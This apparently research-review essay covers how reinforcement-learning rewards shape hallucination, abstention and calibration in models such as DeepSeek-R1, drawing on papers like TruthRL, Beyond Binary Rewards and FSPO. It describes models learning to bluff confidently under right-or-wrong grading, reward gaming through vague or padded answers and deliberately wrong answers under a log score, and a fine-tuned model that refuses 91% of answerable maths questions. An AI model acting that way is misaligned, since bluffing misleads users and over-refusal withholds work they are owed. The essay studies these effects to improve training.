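| 1 / −1 / 0 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.24 |

As in the earlier example, the plain reward scores abstentions and errors the same, but the last column is more relevant to a model's general willingness to answer. Under the plain reward, attempts at this question have a positive average advantage, even though five of the six failed. With the penalty, their average advantage is negative.

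If all six attempts are wrong, the plain reward gives every response 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the model learns to abstain, because each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error gets −0.58.

The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from lucky guesses. If each attempt has a 25% chance of being right, as with a blind guess among four options, at least one of six attempts will succeed 82% of the time. At 5% per attempt, the figure is 26%, and for guessing a random person's birthday it is under 2%. Plain outcome rewards should thus reduce abstention mainly on questions the model sometimes gets right. They should have little effect on questions it almost never gets right, unless the habit of answering spreads to those too.

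This arithmetic applies to questions like those in the training set. It doesn't explain why a model adds true details to a summary, such as "South Korean", because these aren't guesses at a missing answer. They may come from a habit carried over from mathematics and code, or from a different stage of R1's training that encouraged extra detail.

### The argument that grading rewards guessing

The best-known version of this argument concerns test scoring rather than training rewards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff because a blank answer scores zero. If two models differ only in that one always admits uncertainty and the other guesses instead, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that counts only correct answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".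 The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but an honest abstention may still score below an answer containing hallucinations.

This incentive applies to chat models as well, since developers want good benchmark scores for every model they release. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. DeepSeek's app, running R1, made up a title for his dissertation and said it was from Harvard instead of Carnegie Mellon. The incentive affects a reasoning model more directly, because the same scoring rule is also its training reward. But V3 was trained with outcome rewards too, so the argument predicts a difference of degree between V3 and R1.

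Kalai and colleagues also explain why a base model produces falsehoods in the first place. They turn writing into a classification problem. Mix valid statements with an equal number of random errors, and call a statement valid if the base model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

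The fraction is tiny for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

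Both models in a same-base pair inherit this problem, so it can't explain a difference between them. But post-training can teach the two models to handle gaps in their knowledge differently. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, so ordinary chat training can apparently damage calibration too.

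As a remedy, they propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. This is the threshold formula above, solved for the penalty. (They give a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Stating the target matters because a model can then adjust its caution to each test, whereas a hidden penalty favors whichever model happens to have the right amount of caution. The version published in April 2026 emphasizes evaluation in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues).

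### Replies to the argument

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. They claim only that adding more hallucination tests won't fix it while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

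A more basic objection is that no change in grading could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which introduces a questionnaire about how reliable people find language models, describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable because a model can abstain. Both can be right, depending on how hallucination is defined. "I don't know" seems to count as a hallucination if the term covers any mismatch with the true answer, but not if it covers only confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates in the second sense. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

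A rival explanation, which applies particularly to chat models, is that preference training encourages bluffing even without an outcome reward. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. The evidence is mixed, since the Tülu 3 models abstained more often after preference training but also made more confident errors.

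How closely real training follows the incentive is also uncertain. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. The proof shows that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, but training doesn't always find the best response. OpenAI's o1 apparently declined 37% of the PersonQA questions, so its training can't have removed abstention altogether.

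Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. This is a more serious limit for R1's summaries, because most of the details that human annotators found in them wouldn't count as hallucinations.

### Paying for abstention

The most direct test of the arithmetic is to train the same model with different rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did this with two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained both with GRPO on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections, with and without retrieved documents. The rewards were

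plain: +1 if correct, −1 otherwise

three-valued: +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong

The plain reward uses −1 where others use 0, but this does not change GRPO's advantages. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four collections. The abstention percentage is 100 minus the published percentages of correct and wrong answers.

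| | Before training | Plain reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Llama, from memory | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Llama, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

The plain reward nearly eliminated abstention in every case. Correct answers always increased. Wrong answers also increased, except for Llama with documents, where accuracy rose by more than abstention fell. On PersonQA, o3 showed the same pattern of more correct and more wrong answers relative to o1, but here the two trained versions differed only in the reward.

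Compared with the plain reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. On net, only about 12% to 22% of the answers it eliminated had been correct under the plain reward, well below the 50% at which answering is worth the risk.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty for errors at 1. With the plain-reward result, which treats an abstention as an error, this gives four points for checking the threshold formula. The figures are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

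| Reward for abstaining | Answering should pay above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (plain) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise and wrong answers fall at every step, as the formula predicts. This is some of the best evidence that outcome rewards suppress abstention through the incentive itself rather than through general damage from reinforcement learning.

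Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, also gives abstentions 0. A model trained on the same scale as the test is likely to score highest. If abstentions earned half a point on the test, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

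They also describe any group containing a correct answer as discouraging abstention under the three-valued reward, but abstaining has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. In the group of eight above, abstentions got +0.71 despite one correct answer. The training therefore discourages abstention less often than they suggest.

Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, with no reinforcement learning, also eliminated abstention, which is evidence against blaming outcome rewards alone. It produced more wrong answers than the plain reward in all four cases. After fine-tuning, 79% of Qwen's answers from memory were wrong. This supports the earlier explanation for the distilled models' low abstention, that examples which always contain an answer teach a model to answer. By contrast, a version trained with human-preference rewards abstained about as often as before.

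Training a model to abstain can also make it refuse questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tried R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it repeatedly got wrong. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, that model refused 91% of the questions and solved 2%. The model trained with the three-valued reward refused 3% and solved 85%, slightly more than it had solved before training. It had apparently learned something about which questions it could answer, at least for these two kinds of question.

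### Paying for honest confidence

Another option is to let the model answer everything but make it state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward was

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and that reward is p². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting p as its confidence.

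With a logarithmic score, the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score such as Brier's avoids this problem.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO in two experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of these questions were missing at least one necessary paragraph. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. The "other subjects" columns are averages over datasets that the model hadn't trained on. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

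| Training subject | Reward | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Plain | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Plain | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
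| | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on the training subjects by less than a point. On other subjects, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in one experiment and fell by 1.6 in the other.

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their table supports this only for subjects outside the training data. On the training subjects, the plain reward reduced calibration error because the model was right more often, not because it was better at recognizing its mistakes. After plain training on HotpotQA, accuracy and calibration error added up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model claimed to be certain every time. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

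The model was nearly as overconfident before training, with an average stated confidence of about 93% by the same reasoning. Plain rewards therefore seem to have made only a small difference, removing the little caution it had. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the plain reward, because the model trained with it had never practised stating a confidence before the test. Asking that model to analyze its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error on other subjects from 0.46 to 0.39, about where it had been before training.

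This reward doesn't reduce the number of false answers. On HotpotQA, 37.9% of answers were wrong with the Brier term and 37.0% without it. It does give readers a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, provided that the product displays the model's stated confidence and readers pay attention to it. On unfamiliar subjects, that confidence is still unreliable, with an average error of more than 20 points.

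### Paying for sound reasoning steps

The rewards described so far depend only on the final response. Li and Ng propose also checking each sentence of the chain of thought, because they traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. They also present three theorems about why outcome rewards cause hallucination, but they don't consider abstention in any of them.

Their first theorem concerns noisy training. When a model is rarely right, most responses leave it unchanged and an occasional success produces a large update. The variance of these updates is p(1 − p) times a constant, where p is the chance of success, so it is largest at p = 0.5, although the theorem describes it as extremely high when p is small. The noise relative to the average update does grow as p falls. It equals √((1 − p)/p), or about 10 when p is 1%. This noise could make training unstable, but it does not favor false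 statements over honest abstentions.

According to the second theorem, the model must keep its choices varied to find rare correct answers, and this randomness leads to hallucinations. The need for variety is closer to an assumption than a result. Hu and colleagues report in their survey that, in practice, basic reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs less varied, sometimes too much so.

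Li and Ng show that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. This is correct and matches the case above of a group with no successes. It explains why a confident error can persist through training, but not why training would create one. A model that always said "I don't know" would also get no signal to change.

Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), uses the reward

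1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the average score of the reasoning sentences

where a sentence scores 1 if supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. FSPO also changes the direction of training within a response. If a response has a positive advantage but contains a contradicted sentence, the method makes that sentence less probable, and it makes a supported sentence in a failed response more probable. This would address the problem that Atmakuru and Goyal found, in which a correct final answer reinforces false statements made on the way to it. *KnowRL* (2025) likewise adds a reward for factual reasoning to GRPO.

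The training data were 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,000 math problems. The table gives the percentages of truthful or correct responses, including those for V3 and R1.

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 97.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.2% | 29.6% | 23.7% | 89.8% |
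| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 38.2% | 48.0% | 39.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after FSPO | 58.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 75.5% |

FSPO improved the small model on every measure in the table, with no visible loss in mathematics. However, most of the training problems were mathematical, and the table doesn't include a model trained on the same data with a plain reward, so the gains combine the effect of the new reward with the effect of training itself. Li and Ng compare FSPO with plain GRPO only in charts, where FSPO does better on both HaluEval and MATH-500.

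The verifier was Vectara's HHEM, which gives a single score, making it hard to tell an irrelevant sentence from a contradicted one. The improvement on HaluEval peaked at about 2,000 factual questions, so more data didn't help much.

R1 is less truthful than V3 on all three hallucination tests, and on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, the difference is about three standard errors. HaluEval is harder to interpret. The model has to pick the correct answer from two options, so guessing should score about 50%, yet QwQ-32B got 29.6% and a small distilled version of R1 got 11.6%. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a valid choice, perhaps because they reached the output length limit or used the wrong format. Li and Ng count every such failure as a hallucination.

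### Paying for facts in long answers

Unlike short questions, requests for long factual answers, such as biographies, have no single answer that a program can check, and on these the gap between the models in a pair is large. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested two pairs on six sets of such requests. On average, R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than that of the Qwen2.5 chat model trained from the same base. They measured hallucination with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and uses a language model to check each one against web search results.

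This is compatible with R1's better recall on short questions, because models' long answers can differ in how many claims they make and how obscure those claims are. A model with better recall can therefore still have a larger share of its claims unsupported. Some true claims may also fail the check because the search didn't find them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code, but they did not train a model that way to test this.

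They tested a remedy instead. If an answer makes T claims and F of them pass the check, its reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

where λ and μ set the weights, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

Each term in the reward prevents a different kind of bad answer. Rewarding only the share of supported claims taught the model to write short, vague answers, because it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty. Adding a reward for detail still let the model pad its answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term penalizes such answers by comparing them with the starting model's answers.

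A similar threshold applies to single claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims, eight of them supported. Under the first term alone, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 8/11, or 73%. If λ were 0.5, the bonus for detail would lower that threshold to about 45%. So λ, the weight on detail, controls how much the model guesses, much as the penalty for errors does with short questions.

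After a round of fine-tuning and GRPO with this reward, hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 points, and answers contained 23% more supported facts. A judge preferred the new answers to the original model's slightly more often than not, so there was no sign that helpfulness fell. The test isn't fully independent of the training, because Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original. They also didn't test a plain outcome reward, which would be hard to define when no single answer is correct. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims for both coverage and truthfulness, but uses a prepared checklist of facts instead of web searches during training.

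### A true detail under each reward

None of these rewards would clearly have stopped R1 from describing *Weekly Idol* as South Korean. The three-valued reward and the confidence reward apply only to questions with a correct answer. Li and Ng's reward would give the detail a neutral score of 0 if the article neither supported nor contradicted it. Chen and colleagues' reward might even encourage it, because a web search would confirm the claim and the answer would earn a bonus for the extra fact.

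To discourage such additions, a developer would have to penalize any statement that the source doesn't support, even a true one. HHEM could provide the score for this penalty. But if that score were the only reward, the arithmetic of long answers suggests that the safest summary would be very short or a sentence copied from the article, so the developer would also need to reward coverage.
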